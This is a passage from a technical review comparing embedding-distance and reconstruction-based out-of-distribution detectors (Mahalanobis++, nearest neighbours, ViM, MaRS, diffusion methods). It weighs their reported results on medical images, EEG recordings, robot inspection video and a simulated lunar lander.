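$$s(x) = \min_c\ (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The detector stores only the class means and the inverse of $\Sigma$. With 1,000 classes and 2,048-dimensional embeddings, that is about 6 million numbers, regardless of how many training images there were.

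Lee and colleagues tested this on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the abnormal images. When the detector accepted 95% of normal images, it also accepted 45.5% of the house numbers. Two additions cut that share to 3.6%. The first shifts every pixel of the input slightly in the direction that lowers the score, which separated normal from abnormal images better in their experiments. The second combines the scores from several layers.

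Using one covariance matrix for every class assumes that all classes are spread out in the same way. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that this assumption fails badly in some classifiers because the lengths of the embeddings vary far more than the Gaussian model allows. In these classifiers the score depends mostly on length, so an image with a short embedding gets a normal score whatever it shows. Images of a single colour often have short embeddings. Zhou encountered the same problem with small activations when working on residuals.

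Suppose the embeddings of kittens have mean $(10,0)$ and standard deviations of 5 and 1. A kitten at $(20,2)$ scores $2^2+2^2=8$, while an unfamiliar image at $(2,1)$ scores only $1.6^2+1^2\approx3.6$. Müller and Hein divide every embedding by its length before computing the means and the covariance. The second components then become 0.10 for the kitten and 0.45 for the unfamiliar image, so the unfamiliar image is now further from the mean direction of the kitten embeddings. Across 44 classifiers, this change lowered the average share of abnormal images accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%.

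Normalising also discards the information in the length. The readings $(1,1)$ and $(20,20)$ point in the same direction, so a detector that normalised the thermometer readings could not tell C from A. For image classifiers this loss seems to matter less than the gain, since normalisation helped in 41 of the 44 cases.

### Distance to the nearest training embeddings

A class mean is a poor summary when the class forms more than one cluster. Suppose the embeddings of one class form the same two clusters as the sensor readings in the denoising example, centred on −3 and 3. The class mean is 0, so an embedding of 0 gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis score even though hardly any training examples lie there. An embedding of 4, which is ordinary for this class, has a higher squared distance of 1.6.

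Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid means altogether. Their detector stores the embedding of every training example, divided by its length. It normalises the embedding of a new input in the same way, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, sorts the stored embeddings by their distance from $z$, and takes the distance to the $k$-th:

$$s_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert$$

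In the two-cluster example, we have to skip the normalisation because it would turn every number into 1 or −1. Training data are 27 times sparser at 0 than at 4, so in a large training set the $k$-th neighbour is about 27 times as far from 0 as from 4, and the detector correctly ranks 0 as more abnormal than 4. Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the nearest one also prevents a single stray training example from making an abnormal input look normal.

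The method needs much more storage. Sun and colleagues used ImageNet, with about 1,000 images in each of 1,000 classes, and stored an embedding of 2,048 numbers for each image, or roughly two billion numbers in total. When they used a random 1% of the training images and reduced $k$ in proportion, from 1,000 to 10, the method did almost as well, accepting 39.2% of abnormal images instead of 38.5%.

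Normalisation made a far larger difference, lowering the share of accepted abnormal images by 61 percentage points. Normal images had longer embeddings than abnormal ones in this classifier, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions.

With the same ImageNet classifier, a Mahalanobis detector accepted 63.2% of abnormal images. Sun and colleagues attribute the advantage of their nearest-neighbour detector to ImageNet's many classes, which make the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussian assumption less plausible. The advantage may not be general, since nearest neighbours did worse on average than the normalised Mahalanobis distance in Müller and Hein's tests (48.9% against 34.9%).

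### Splitting the distance into code and residual

We can relate the Mahalanobis distance to reconstruction error exactly in a simple case. Suppose that the embedding is the input itself, that there is only one class, with mean zero, and that the autoencoder is linear with $d$ code units. The matrix $\Sigma$ is then the covariance of the data, with principal directions $u_i$ and variances $v_i$. As with the weighted residual, the squared distance is a sum over these directions, which we can cut after the $d$-th term:

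$$x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x = \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{(u_i\cdot x)^2}{v_i}}_{\text{code}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=d+1}^{n}\frac{(u_i\cdot x)^2}{v_i}}_{\text{residual}}$$

The code part covers the directions that the autoencoder keeps, and it equals the squared Mahalanobis distance of the input's code from the average code. Hidden units need not correspond to principal directions, but this doesn't matter here. If an invertible matrix $Q$ mixes the units, the code $h$ becomes $Qh$ and its covariance $\Sigma_h$ becomes $Q\Sigma_hQ^{\top}$, and then $Q$ cancels:

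$$(Qh)^{\top}(Q\Sigma_hQ^{\top})^{-1}(Qh) = h^{\top}\Sigma_h^{-1}h$$

The residual part covers the discarded directions. It is the covariance-weighted residual score, restricted to the directions in which the residual varies. Plain reconstruction error sums the same squared components without dividing each by its variance.

For the thermometers, the variances are 4 along the common direction and 0.04 along the disagreement.

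| Point | Readings | Code part | Residual part | Full squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 50 | 50.5 |
| C | (20, 20) | 200 | 0 | 200 |

A threshold of 6 on the full distance catches both B and C and, if the data are Gaussian, also flags about 5% of normal inputs. Reconstruction error alone misses C, and the distance between codes alone misses B because B has the same code as A.

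Widening the code does not change the full distance, since it only moves terms from the residual part to the code part. When we added a pressure gauge and gave the network three code units, it reconstructed B perfectly and the residual became useless, but the code part for B was 50.5.

Separate thresholds for the two parts of the distance can catch anomalies that a threshold on their sum would miss. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, the code has 16 units, and an abnormal input deviates by 5 standard deviations in one of the 16 directions that the code keeps. This raises the expected squared distance by 24. For Gaussian data, the code part of the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 5.7 across normal inputs, so an increase of 24 is easy to detect. The full squared distance sums 784 terms and has a standard deviation of about 40, so the same increase is within ordinary variation.

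The split is no longer exact for a non-linear autoencoder. The code still gives a position along a learned surface, and the residual still gives a distance from that surface, but training does not determine how the encoder spaces out the codes. For the parabola, an encoder that outputs $x_1$ and one that outputs $x_1^3$ give identical reconstructions if the second decoder takes the cube root. The point $(2,4)$ lies on the parabola but outside the training range. Its code is about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean with the first encoder and about 21 with the second.

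### Which part matters in a trained classifier

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, split the 512-dimensional embeddings of a CIFAR-10 classifier in the same way. The first nine principal directions held about 70% of the variance and almost all the information needed to tell the classes apart. A simple classifier given only those nine reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. Given the other 503, it reached 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

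Detecting house numbers depended on the other 503 directions. The distance in those directions, measured from one overall mean, had an AUROC of 0.939, as good as the full distance. When Kamoi and Kobayashi used separate class means, the distance in the nine main directions alone reached only 0.881, slightly below plain Euclidean distance (0.893).

The distance from one overall mean, measured in the 503 directions, equals the weighted residual of a linear autoencoder with nine code units trained on the classifier's embeddings. So in this test, the Mahalanobis detector succeeded because of something that an autoencoder on frozen features can also measure. Lee and colleagues derived their score from the way a classifier separates its classes, but this result suggests that the derivation does not explain why the score works.

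The directions with the least variance can also make detection worse. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) applied large pretrained image models to new tasks and dropped the directions that held the last 1% or 5% of the variance, because dividing by a tiny variance magnifies noise. This raised the AUROC in 22 of 24 comparisons. The two findings are compatible if the most useful directions have less variance than the few that separate the classes but more than the many that hardly vary.

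### Adding the code distance to the reconstruction error

A detector can also measure distance in an autoencoder's own code. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, had trained an autoencoder on the MNIST digit 0 and found other digits that it copied better than it copied nearly half of the new 0s. They suspected that these digits were like C, close to the learned surface but far from the training codes. Guo and colleagues had already combined an autoencoder with a search for nearest neighbours among the codes, but that search needs the whole training set each time. Denouden and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance instead:

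$$\text{novelty}(x) = \alpha\,D_M(g(x)) + \beta\,\ell(x,\hat{x})$$

$D_M$ is the distance of the code $g(x)$ from the average training code, and $\ell$ is the reconstruction error. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the reciprocals of the standard deviations of $D_M$ and $\ell$ on held-out normal images, so that neither term dominates the sum.

They trained a separate autoencoder for each digit, treating only that digit as normal, and tried ten code widths from 2 to 798 units. The table gives the share of abnormal digits that each score accepted when it accepted 95% of normal ones. Each row uses the width that worked best for reconstruction error alone, so the comparison favours the older method.

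| Normal digit | Code units | Reconstruction error | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 47.4% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 72.3% | 41.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 38.6% | 25.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 27.2% | 65.6% |
| 6 | 8 | 38.0% | 28.0% |
| 7 | 4 | 39.3% | 20.9% |
| 8 | 8 | 99.8% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 8 | 50.6% | 26.3% |

The combined score was better for eight of the ten digits, and the average fell from 41.8% to 30.8%. For the digit 8, reconstruction error alone was nearly useless at this threshold, and adding the code distance recovered some detections. For the digit 5, adding it made the detector much worse. The code there had only two units, so many other digits may have had codes close to those of the 5s, in which case the distance added mostly noise. An engineer with only normal images could not tell in advance whether adding the distance would help or hurt on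 a new task.

The combined score helped most when the code was too wide for reconstruction error to work well. With 2 as the normal digit and 64 code units, reconstruction error accepted every abnormal digit at this threshold, while the combined score accepted 27.7%. This fits the linear case, where the code part gains whatever the residual loses. But at 798 units the combined score accepted 98.9%, possibly because the covariance matrix then has over 300,000 distinct entries and there were only about 5,000 training images of each digit to estimate them from.

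Some detectors drop the reconstruction error and keep only the code distance. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) proposes this for a particle accelerator in which a neural network sets the strengths of 22 magnets. A variational autoencoder compresses each beam profile from 16,000 numbers to a code of three numbers. If the code is too far from the normal codes, a slower controller that does not rely on the neural network takes over. When Saxena and Scheinker moved one magnet by up to a metre in a simulation, the distance rose from about 2–4 to about 5–6. The reconstruction error also rose, so this case does not show that the code distance detects anything the reconstruction error would miss. They report no detection or false-alarm rates.

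### What a label-trained embedding leaves out

The exact split relied on the embedding being the whole input. Most embedding-distance detectors instead use a classifier's embedding, and training on labels does nothing to preserve information that does not help predict the label.

The valve controller that used only one thermometer had this blind spot, and changing the distance measure cannot remove it. If a classifier labels the pipe "hot" or "cold" from the average of the two readings, A and B both have the embedding 1, so any distance measure, whether to class means or nearest neighbours, gives them the same score. C has the embedding 20, so the detector would still catch it.

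An autoencoder trained on the raw readings also loses the disagreement in its code, but the loss shows up in the residual. An embedding-distance detector does not reconstruct the input, so it has no residual that would show this loss.

Real classifiers lose less information than this one. Kamoi and Kobayashi's 503 directions were nearly useless for classification, yet they kept enough information to detect images of house numbers. But that was a side effect of training, which doesn't guarantee that a classifier will keep the feature that changes. Lee and colleagues often got better detection from earlier layers than from the last one, which suggests that some useful information had been lost by the last layer.

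Embeddings trained without labels also lose information, though not the same information as those trained with labels. Salhab, Ameyed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence*, use contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same image and different embeddings to different images. They then group the embeddings into clusters and measure an input's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster. They report an AUROC of 0.999 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, which is an easy pair to separate. Their alterations include changes to brightness, contrast and hue, so training encourages the network to ignore these properties. A detector that uses these embeddings might therefore miss the change when a new camera distorts colours.

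### Combining the residual with the classifier's output

More information is lost between the embedding and the classifier's output. A classifier multiplies its embedding by a matrix to get one number per class, the *logit*, and then uses the *softmax* function to turn the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With 2,048 numbers in the embedding and 1,000 classes, an embedding can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without altering any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier experiment that used this to alter images until they looked unlike anything in the training set, while the classifier remained confident.

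ViM, the detector that came close to SAID on ResNet-50, therefore adds the residual of the embedding to the logits. It shifts the embeddings so that the logits need no added constants, finds the $D$ directions that account for most of the training embeddings, and computes the residual $r$, the part of an embedding that lies outside those directions. This is the residual of a linear autoencoder with $D$ code units, except that the origin is not the mean of the data. *In or Out?* (2023) follows Wang and colleagues' advice and sets $D$ to 1,000 for embeddings of 2,048 numbers or more.

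ViM then treats the residual as evidence for an extra class, "none of the above". It multiplies the residual's length by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that the result is on average as large as the highest logit of a training image. The score is the probability that softmax gives to the extra class:

$$\mathrm{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha\lVert r\rVert}}{e^{\alpha\lVert r\rVert}+\sum_{c} e^{l_c}}$$

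where $l_c$ is the logit of class $c$. Suppose that training images have a highest logit of 10 and a residual of length 2 on average, so $\alpha=5$. An image with logits of 10, 1 and 0 and a residual of 2 scores 0.50. If the residual grows to 3, the score rises to 0.99. It also rises above 0.99 if the residual stays at 2 but the logits are 4, 3 and 3, because the image no longer resembles any class strongly.

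The logits add information the residual lacks about how closely an image resembles each known class. Wang and colleagues found that the residual alone did worse on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, where the differences between classes are subtle. With one ImageNet classifier, ViM reached an average AUROC of 0.909 on four collections of abnormal images, compared with 0.866 for the best competing method.

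But logits cannot replace the code distance. If an embedding lies entirely within the $D$ main directions and has a positive highest logit, making it 20 times as long leaves its residual at zero and multiplies its highest logit by 20, so ViM scores it as even more normal. ViM would therefore miss an embedding that relates to its neighbours as C does to A. The Mahalanobis distance would flag it, unless the embeddings were normalised first.

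## Reconstruction and embedding distance compared on the same data

The thermometer examples show what each score can miss, but not which of these cases is common in practice or how well either score works with limited data. Comparing AUROCs from separate papers can't answer these questions either, because an AUROC depends on the normal inputs, the abnormal inputs and the network that computes the embeddings. For a fair comparison, both kinds of detector must score the same inputs.

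### Frozen embeddings of medical images

Di Salvo and colleagues made the most direct comparison when they tested MaRS, their covariance-weighted residual. They used a small, frozen vision transformer, which they had not adapted to medicine, to turn each medical image into an embedding of 384 numbers. Their autoencoder compressed each embedding to a code of 128 numbers, then rebuilt the embedding from that code.

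In three of the five tests, the normal images were microscope pictures of cells from tumour tissue. The abnormal images were similar pictures from other imaging devices (a covariate shift), pictures from other species and types of cancer (a "near" shift), or cells from unrelated medical applications (a "far" shift). The fourth test treated chest X-rays of adults as normal and those of children as abnormal. The fifth treated melanocytic skin lesions, which grow from pigment-producing cells, as abnormal and other skin lesions as normal.

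The table shows AUROCs averaged over three runs. Mahalanobis++ is the length-normalised distance of Müller and Hein, and the linear residual comes from principal component analysis.

| Detector | Cells, new device | Cells, near | Cells, far | Children's X-rays | Skin lesions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, squared error | 0.8648 | 0.7780 | 0.9987 | 0.9273 | 0.5090 | 0.8156 |
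| Nearest neighbours | 0.9092 | 0.8010 | 0.9995 | 0.9055 | 0.5742 | 0.8379 |
| Linear residual | 0.9209 | 0.8292 | 1.0000 | 0.9290 | 0.5725 | 0.8503 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.9256 | 0.8380 | 0.9999 | 0.9309 | 0.5724 | 0.8534 |
| MaRS (autoencoder, weighted error) | 0.9343 | 0.8343 | 0.9998 | 0.9400 | 0.5924 | 0.8601 |

With the plain squared error, the autoencoder came last on average, behind both distance detectors. Weighting the same residuals by their covariance raised its score by 4.45 points on a scale of 100 and moved it to first place. That gain is larger than any gap between the other four detectors.

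The linear residual beat the plain autoencoder in all five tests, although it is simpler. Di Salvo and colleagues attribute the autoencoder's poor results to its unweighted score, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the linear residual also uses an unweighted squared length. A likely reason for the difference is that the linear residual contains only directions in which normal embeddings vary little, because the projection keeps the others. An autoencoder leaves some error in every direction, so ordinary variation can hide the useful part of that error. The linear residual may therefore already have part of the benefit of weighting. The experiment did not include a weighted linear residual, so it doesn't show whether the non-linear autoencoder contributes anything.

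MaRS beat Mahalanobis++ by only 0.67 points on average, and more than half of that came from the skin lesions. Mahalanobis++ was slightly better on the near shift, and the two were nearly equal on the far shift. Even the best score on the skin lesions, 0.5924, is poor. The detectors had only 1,535 varied training images for this test.

Di Salvo and colleagues report that the advantage of MaRS is statistically significant ($p < 0.05$). They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results by size and checks whether the larger ones favor one method more than chance would explain. Three runs of five tests gave them 15 pairs, but these pairs are not independent. Mahalanobis++ involves no randomness, so each of its five results appears three times, each time paired with a new run of MaRS on the same images. The same test on the five averages in the table gives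 a two-sided $p$ of 0.31, so the data are compatible with no real difference between the two methods.

The detectors also received slightly different inputs. MaRS used embeddings from just before the transformer's final normalisation layer, and the distance detectors used embeddings from after it. This choice is reasonable because each method worked better with its own version, but Di Salvo and colleagues compared the versions on the same datasets they used for the final results.

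Di Salvo and colleagues also tested larger embeddings of 768 numbers and a second family of image models. MaRS beat Mahalanobis++ in almost every combination on the X-rays and skin lesions. Mahalanobis++ generally did worse as the embeddings grew, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating a large covariance matrix. But MaRS has to invert a matrix of the same size, so this explanation works only if the autoencoder's residuals are easier to model than the embeddings.

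### Larger image benchmarks

The cell images came from *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks that also includes brain scans. On the brain scans, the linear residual and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance had similar AUROCs: 0.939 and 0.926 for scans from a different scanner, and averages of 0.967 and 0.962 for near shifts. Nearest neighbours did better than both, with 0.976 for the different scanner and 0.977 for near shifts, although it did worse than the linear residual in Di Salvo and colleagues' tests. A Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers did best, with 1.000 and 0.995. On this data, the choice of layers mattered more than the choice between residual and distance. All these detectors reached 1.000 on far shifts, so those results can't be used to rank them.

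ViM, which adds logits to the linear residual, slightly outperformed the residual alone on the brain scans. In Di Salvo and colleagues' tests, however, its average AUROC was 0.574, compared with 0.850 for the linear residual. Its logits there came from a small classifier trained on medical labels, and the boundaries between medical classes are often unclear. Combining a residual with an unreliable signal can thus lose useful information that the residual contains.

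Müller and Hein's comparison is the largest for ordinary photographs. ViM was the strongest earlier method in it, but on average it accepted seven percentage points more abnormal images than Mahalanobis++. With some classifiers, ViM was as good or slightly better. This result favours distance on ImageNet, but it is weak evidence about autoencoders because ViM's residual is linear and its score also depends on the logits.

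*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes the linear residual more flexible without training an autoencoder. It applies a fixed non-linear function to each embedding, producing, for example, 4,096 new numbers, and computes the linear residual of those. Curved regularities in the embeddings can become nearly flat after this transformation, much as the points on the parabola lie on a flat surface once we add $x_1^2$ as a third number. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes both the linear and kernel versions, and notes that the kernel method's developers reported better detection than with the linear one. Someone still has to choose the width of the function and the number of components. The number of components plays the same role as the width of an autoencoder's code.

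### Copying pixels or copying embeddings

The methods above all reconstruct embeddings. Reconstructing the image itself works less well when abnormal images look similar to normal ones but show something else. The evidence comes from *diffusion models*, which are denoising networks trained at many noise levels, mainly to generate images. To use one as a detector, an engineer adds noise to an image, removes it with the model, and measures how much the result differs from the original.

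Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, tested such detectors on four image collections, using each in turn as normal and the other three as abnormal. The reconstruction detector DDPM-OOD easily distinguished house numbers from normal images, with an AUROC of 0.992 when the normal images were faces and 0.944 when they were CIFAR-10 photographs. It did worse at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of different classes. Its AUROC was 0.618 with CIFAR-10 as normal and 0.462, slightly below chance, with CIFAR-100 as normal.

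Javid and colleagues prove that, if the denoiser is ideal for normal images, the gap between the average errors on abnormal and normal images has two parts. The first is the difference in how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise, even with a denoiser designed for each. The second, which is never negative, is the extra error from using the normal-image denoiser on abnormal images. Suppose the unavoidable error is 10 for normal images and 4 for abnormal ones, and using the wrong denoiser adds 3. The abnormal images then have a total error of 7, lower than the normal images' 10, so they look more normal.

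Their own detector, DUO, adds a measure of how much the model's hidden features change when the noisy image changes slightly. This raised the average AUROC over all 12 pairs from 0.817 to 0.897, and the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.618 to 0.876. With the roles reversed, DUO's AUROC was still only 0.657.

The main comparison in *DUO* has no embedding-distance detector. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) comes closer, with a score based on how probable an image's embeddings are. It reports an AUROC of 0.942 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, compared with 0.880 for the best pixel-based diffusion method it surveys. It attributes the gap to the classes forming distinct groups among the embeddings but not among the pixels. However, the score uses several encoders, so part of the gain may come from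 what those encoders had learned rather than from how it scores their embeddings.

*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) compares pixels, embeddings and distances on the same videos from a robot that inspects industrial gauges. Ho, Ginting and colleagues sorted the videos into successful readings, known failures such as a partly hidden gauge, and abnormal cases such as glare, shadow or blur. They trained one world model on 14 successful videos and another on 14 failures. Both models used Cosmos, a frozen NVIDIA network, to compress each frame to a code and to decode the predicted code. A video counted as abnormal if its score exceeded the thresholds of both models.

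With thresholds at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, the pixel error detected 49% of the 53 abnormal videos and correctly classified only 49% of the known failures and 40% of the successes. Ho and colleagues explain that Cosmos was built to reconstruct video in general, so it also reconstructs bad frames well. They report that compressing the frames more strongly helped, but the share of abnormal videos detected fell to 45%.

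The difference between the predicted and actual codes of the next frame was far more useful, classifying about 91% of each group correctly. This score is also a residual, but of embeddings instead of pixels. Two simple distances, Euclidean distance and cosine distance from an average code, recognised only 55% and 40% of the abnormal videos. The choice of score therefore mattered here too, not just the use of embeddings.

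### Two failures of the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance detected all 53 of the robot's abnormal videos at every threshold. Ho and colleagues still consider the prediction error more reliable, because the distance overfitted the calibration videos and could reject a successful reading just because it looked different. A compressed frame has at least 576 numbers, so its covariance matrix has over 166,000 distinct entries, and only 45 successful and 37 failed videos were available for calibration. Regularising the matrix made the distance more stable but removed much of the separation between normal and abnormal videos.

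The figures for normal videos also look odd. The Mahalanobis distance reportedly classified exactly 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures correctly at the 90% threshold, and exactly 95% of each at the 95% threshold. Neither percentage is possible with 45 or 37 test videos. For example, 90% of 45 is 40.5. The percentages match the thresholds, so they may not be test results, in which case the false-alarm rate on new videos is unknown. At the 95% threshold, the distance flagged abnormal videos an average of six seconds before a person noticed the problem, in videos about ten seconds long. This could be early detection, but a detector that reacts to anything new would also respond early.

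More data does not always prevent failure. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, used two hospital collections of electroencephalograms, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The collections, TUAB and CAUEEG, each had more than 1,000 patients. For each collection, they trained a classifier to make a diagnosis and measured the Mahalanobis distance in its last hidden layer. They then altered the test recordings in ways that could happen by accident, such as plugging in electrodes in the wrong order or applying the wrong filter.

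Bomatter and Gouk did not test an autoencoder. The best alternative in most of their tests was Signal in the Noise (SITN), which uses a generative model trained on the recordings, without labels, to turn random noise into recordings. SITN runs this model backwards to turn a recording into noise, then checks whether that noise has the expected Gaussian distribution. The table shows the AUROCs for the strongest version of each change and for one of the three changes of reference electrode.

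| Change to the recording | Mahalanobis, TUAB | Mahalanobis, CAUEEG | SITN, TUAB | SITN, CAUEEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different reference electrode (Cz) | 0.851 | 0.925 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.775 | 0.799 | 0.942 | 0.968 |
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.654 | 0.640 | 0.989 | 0.992 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz weakened | 0.541 | 0.519 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz weakened | 0.285 | 0.153 | 0.872 | 0.899 |

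When a filter weakened the low frequencies, the Mahalanobis distance scored far below chance, usually rating the altered recordings as more normal than the originals. The results got worse as the filter removed more. On TUAB, the AUROC was 0.348 with a cutoff at 2 Hz, 0.321 at 4 Hz and 0.285 at 8 Hz. This may be because slow waves make up much of the signal, so removing them shrinks the classifier's activations and moves the embeddings closer to the class means. If so, this is the problem of short embeddings that Müller and Hein found in image classifiers, and normalising the lengths might help.

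A model of the raw recordings can fail in a similar way. The same generative model assigned higher probabilities to smoother signals, so when the high frequencies were weakened, using probability alone as the score gave AUROCs of 0.016 and 0.007. An autoencoder might also miss this change, because smooth signals are easier to copy, as grey images were for the autoencoder trained on photographs. The experiment therefore shows a serious weakness in one distance detector but gives no reason to expect reconstruction error to do better.

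### Faults that develop over time

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares an autoencoder and a Mahalanobis detector on a simulated spacecraft landing on the moon. A trained policy fires the engines based on eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt. Mittag and colleagues fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, then tested them on nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, delayed readings, a stuck engine and gradually changing dynamics. They ran 20 flights for each kind, with the fault starting a third of the way through.

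The autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.649 for the Mahalanobis distance. At the threshold that catches 95% of abnormal time steps, the autoencoder also flagged 66.8% of normal ones and the Mahalanobis distance flagged 74.3%. Each detector flagged about 95% of normal steps on at least one fault, as random scores would. With thresholds set on normal flights, the Mahalanobis distance raised its first alarm after 109 steps on average, compared with 130 for the autoencoder. It detected an abrupt shift of all the readings immediately, with an AUROC of 0.981.

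Some scores rise as the spacecraft lands even when nothing is wrong, so the comparison has to account for the time in the flight. On normal flights, Mahalanobis scores were higher in the later part than in the earlier part (AUROC 0.661), but autoencoder scores were not (0.457). Comparing scores from before and after a fault would therefore have favoured the Mahalanobis distance, so Mittag and colleagues compared each faulty time step with the same time step of a normal flight.

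Neither detector was the best for any of the nine faults. The highest average AUROC, 0.874, came from a set of networks that, like DreamerV3's world model, predict the next state from the current state and the action. Delayed readings were hard to detect even with these networks, which had an AUROC of 0.697 on that fault.

The evidence covers one simulator and one policy. The Mahalanobis detector also worked directly on the recorded flight data, not on embeddings from the policy's network, so the result doesn't show how a distance computed in the policy's hidden layers would have performed.

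### Cost, labels and locating the abnormal part

An autoencoder has to be trained, and Di Salvo and colleagues used 50 passes over the embeddings to do it. A Mahalanobis detector or a linear residual needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, which take a single pass to compute. The linear residual also beat the plain autoencoder in all five medical tests, so it makes sense to try it first.

A detector's memory use depends mostly on whether it keeps its training examples. Di Salvo and colleagues' autoencoder has about 200,000 weights, and the residual's covariance matrix adds about 74,000 distinct numbers. A nearest-neighbour detector stores 384 numbers for each training image, or about 590,000 for the 1,535 skin lesions, and the total grows with every image added. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) points out that such a store does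 not reduce to a fixed-size summary and usually requires maintaining a search index.

*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that, on ImageNet, a nearest-neighbour search through all 1,281,167 training embeddings used nearly 20 GiB of memory and took 16 milliseconds per image. Computing the kernel residual used less than 100 MiB and took less than 1 millisecond. Keeping only a random 1% of the embeddings, as Sun and colleagues did with little loss, would reduce the search's memory use to about 0.2 GiB.

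These times don't include computing the embedding, which adds little time if the monitored model computes it anyway. A detector that reconstructs pixels has to run a second network, which can be slow if that network is a diffusion model. On one A100 graphics processor, Javid and colleagues measured 3.6 seconds per image for DDPM-OOD and 191 seconds for a method that hides parts of the image and fills them in. DUO took 0.28 seconds, which is still too slow for a camera that delivers 20 images a second.

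Mahalanobis++ needs class labels, while nearest neighbours, linear residuals and autoencoders don't, which is an advantage in medicine, where labels can be scarce or wrong. Kamoi and Kobayashi also used the Mahalanobis distance without labels, by measuring from one overall mean, and got good results on house numbers.

Reconstruction has a clearer advantage in locating the abnormal part of an input, because large values in an image's residual can mark a lesion or an unfamiliar object. The residuals of Domberg and Schildbach's world model similarly indicated the robot arm's defective elbow. Residuals still need careful interpretation, since an autoencoder can also reconstruct harmless details poorly, such as the speed limit sign that raised the error in a normal drive.

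This advantage largely disappears when the autoencoder reconstructs a single embedding of the whole image. MaRS produces a residual of 384 numbers, none of which corresponds to a place in the image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that engineers can measure reconstruction error in either pixels or features. The medical results suggest that they may have to choose between a useful map and better detection. A distance detector can also produce a map if it compares separate embeddings for small patches of the image. PaDiM, one of the embedding methods Ho and colleagues list, does this.

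### Results by type of shift

The table lists the main results by type of shift. Numbers between 0 and 1 are AUROCs. The last row comes from Suresh and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment.

| Type of shift | Reconstruction | Embedding distance | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New imaging device | Cells: 0.865 plain, 0.934 weighted. Brain scans: 0.939 (linear) | Cells: 0.926 (Mahalanobis++). Brain scans: 0.926 (Mahalanobis), 0.976 (neighbours) | Moderate. Two kinds of medical image, and the best method differs between them |
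| Different patients (children's X-rays) | 0.927 plain, 0.940 weighted | 0.931 (Mahalanobis++) | Thin. One test with small differences |
| Related but unfamiliar content | Cells: 0.834 weighted. Skin: 0.592 weighted. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100: 0.618 (pixels) | Cells: 0.838. Skin: 0.572 (both Mahalanobis++) | Mixed. Skin results are close to chance, and the CIFAR comparison included no distance detector |
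| Unrelated content | Cells: 0.999 plain, 1.000 weighted | Cells: 1.000 | Consistent, but the tests are too easy to rank the methods |
| Glare, shadow or blur in video | 49% of abnormal videos recognised from pixels, 91% from predicted codes | 100% (Mahalanobis), but overfitted | Thin. 53 abnormal videos, and doubtful figures for normal ones |
| Wrong filter on a brain recording | Not tested | 0.153 to 0.348 with low frequencies weakened | Thin. Clear failure of one distance detector, no autoencoder for comparison |
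| Faults in sensors, engines or dynamics | 0.705 | 0.649, measured on raw flight data | Thin. One simulator and one policy |
| Typos in 20% of words | 0.815 (energy score) | 0.762 (Mahalanobis) | Thin. One small model, and no separate result for reconstruction error |

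## What an alarm says about the monitored model

Almost every figure in the last section measures how well a detector separates normal inputs from unfamiliar or altered ones, but engineers usually install a detector to find out when the monitored model is making a mistake. An alarm might support any of three claims, from weakest to strongest: the input is unusual, the input breaks an assumption the model relies on, or the model's output is wrong.

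An input can be unusual without breaking any assumption the model relies on. For example, an autoencoder can reconstruct an unfamiliar billboard badly even though the billboard has no effect on a steering network's output.

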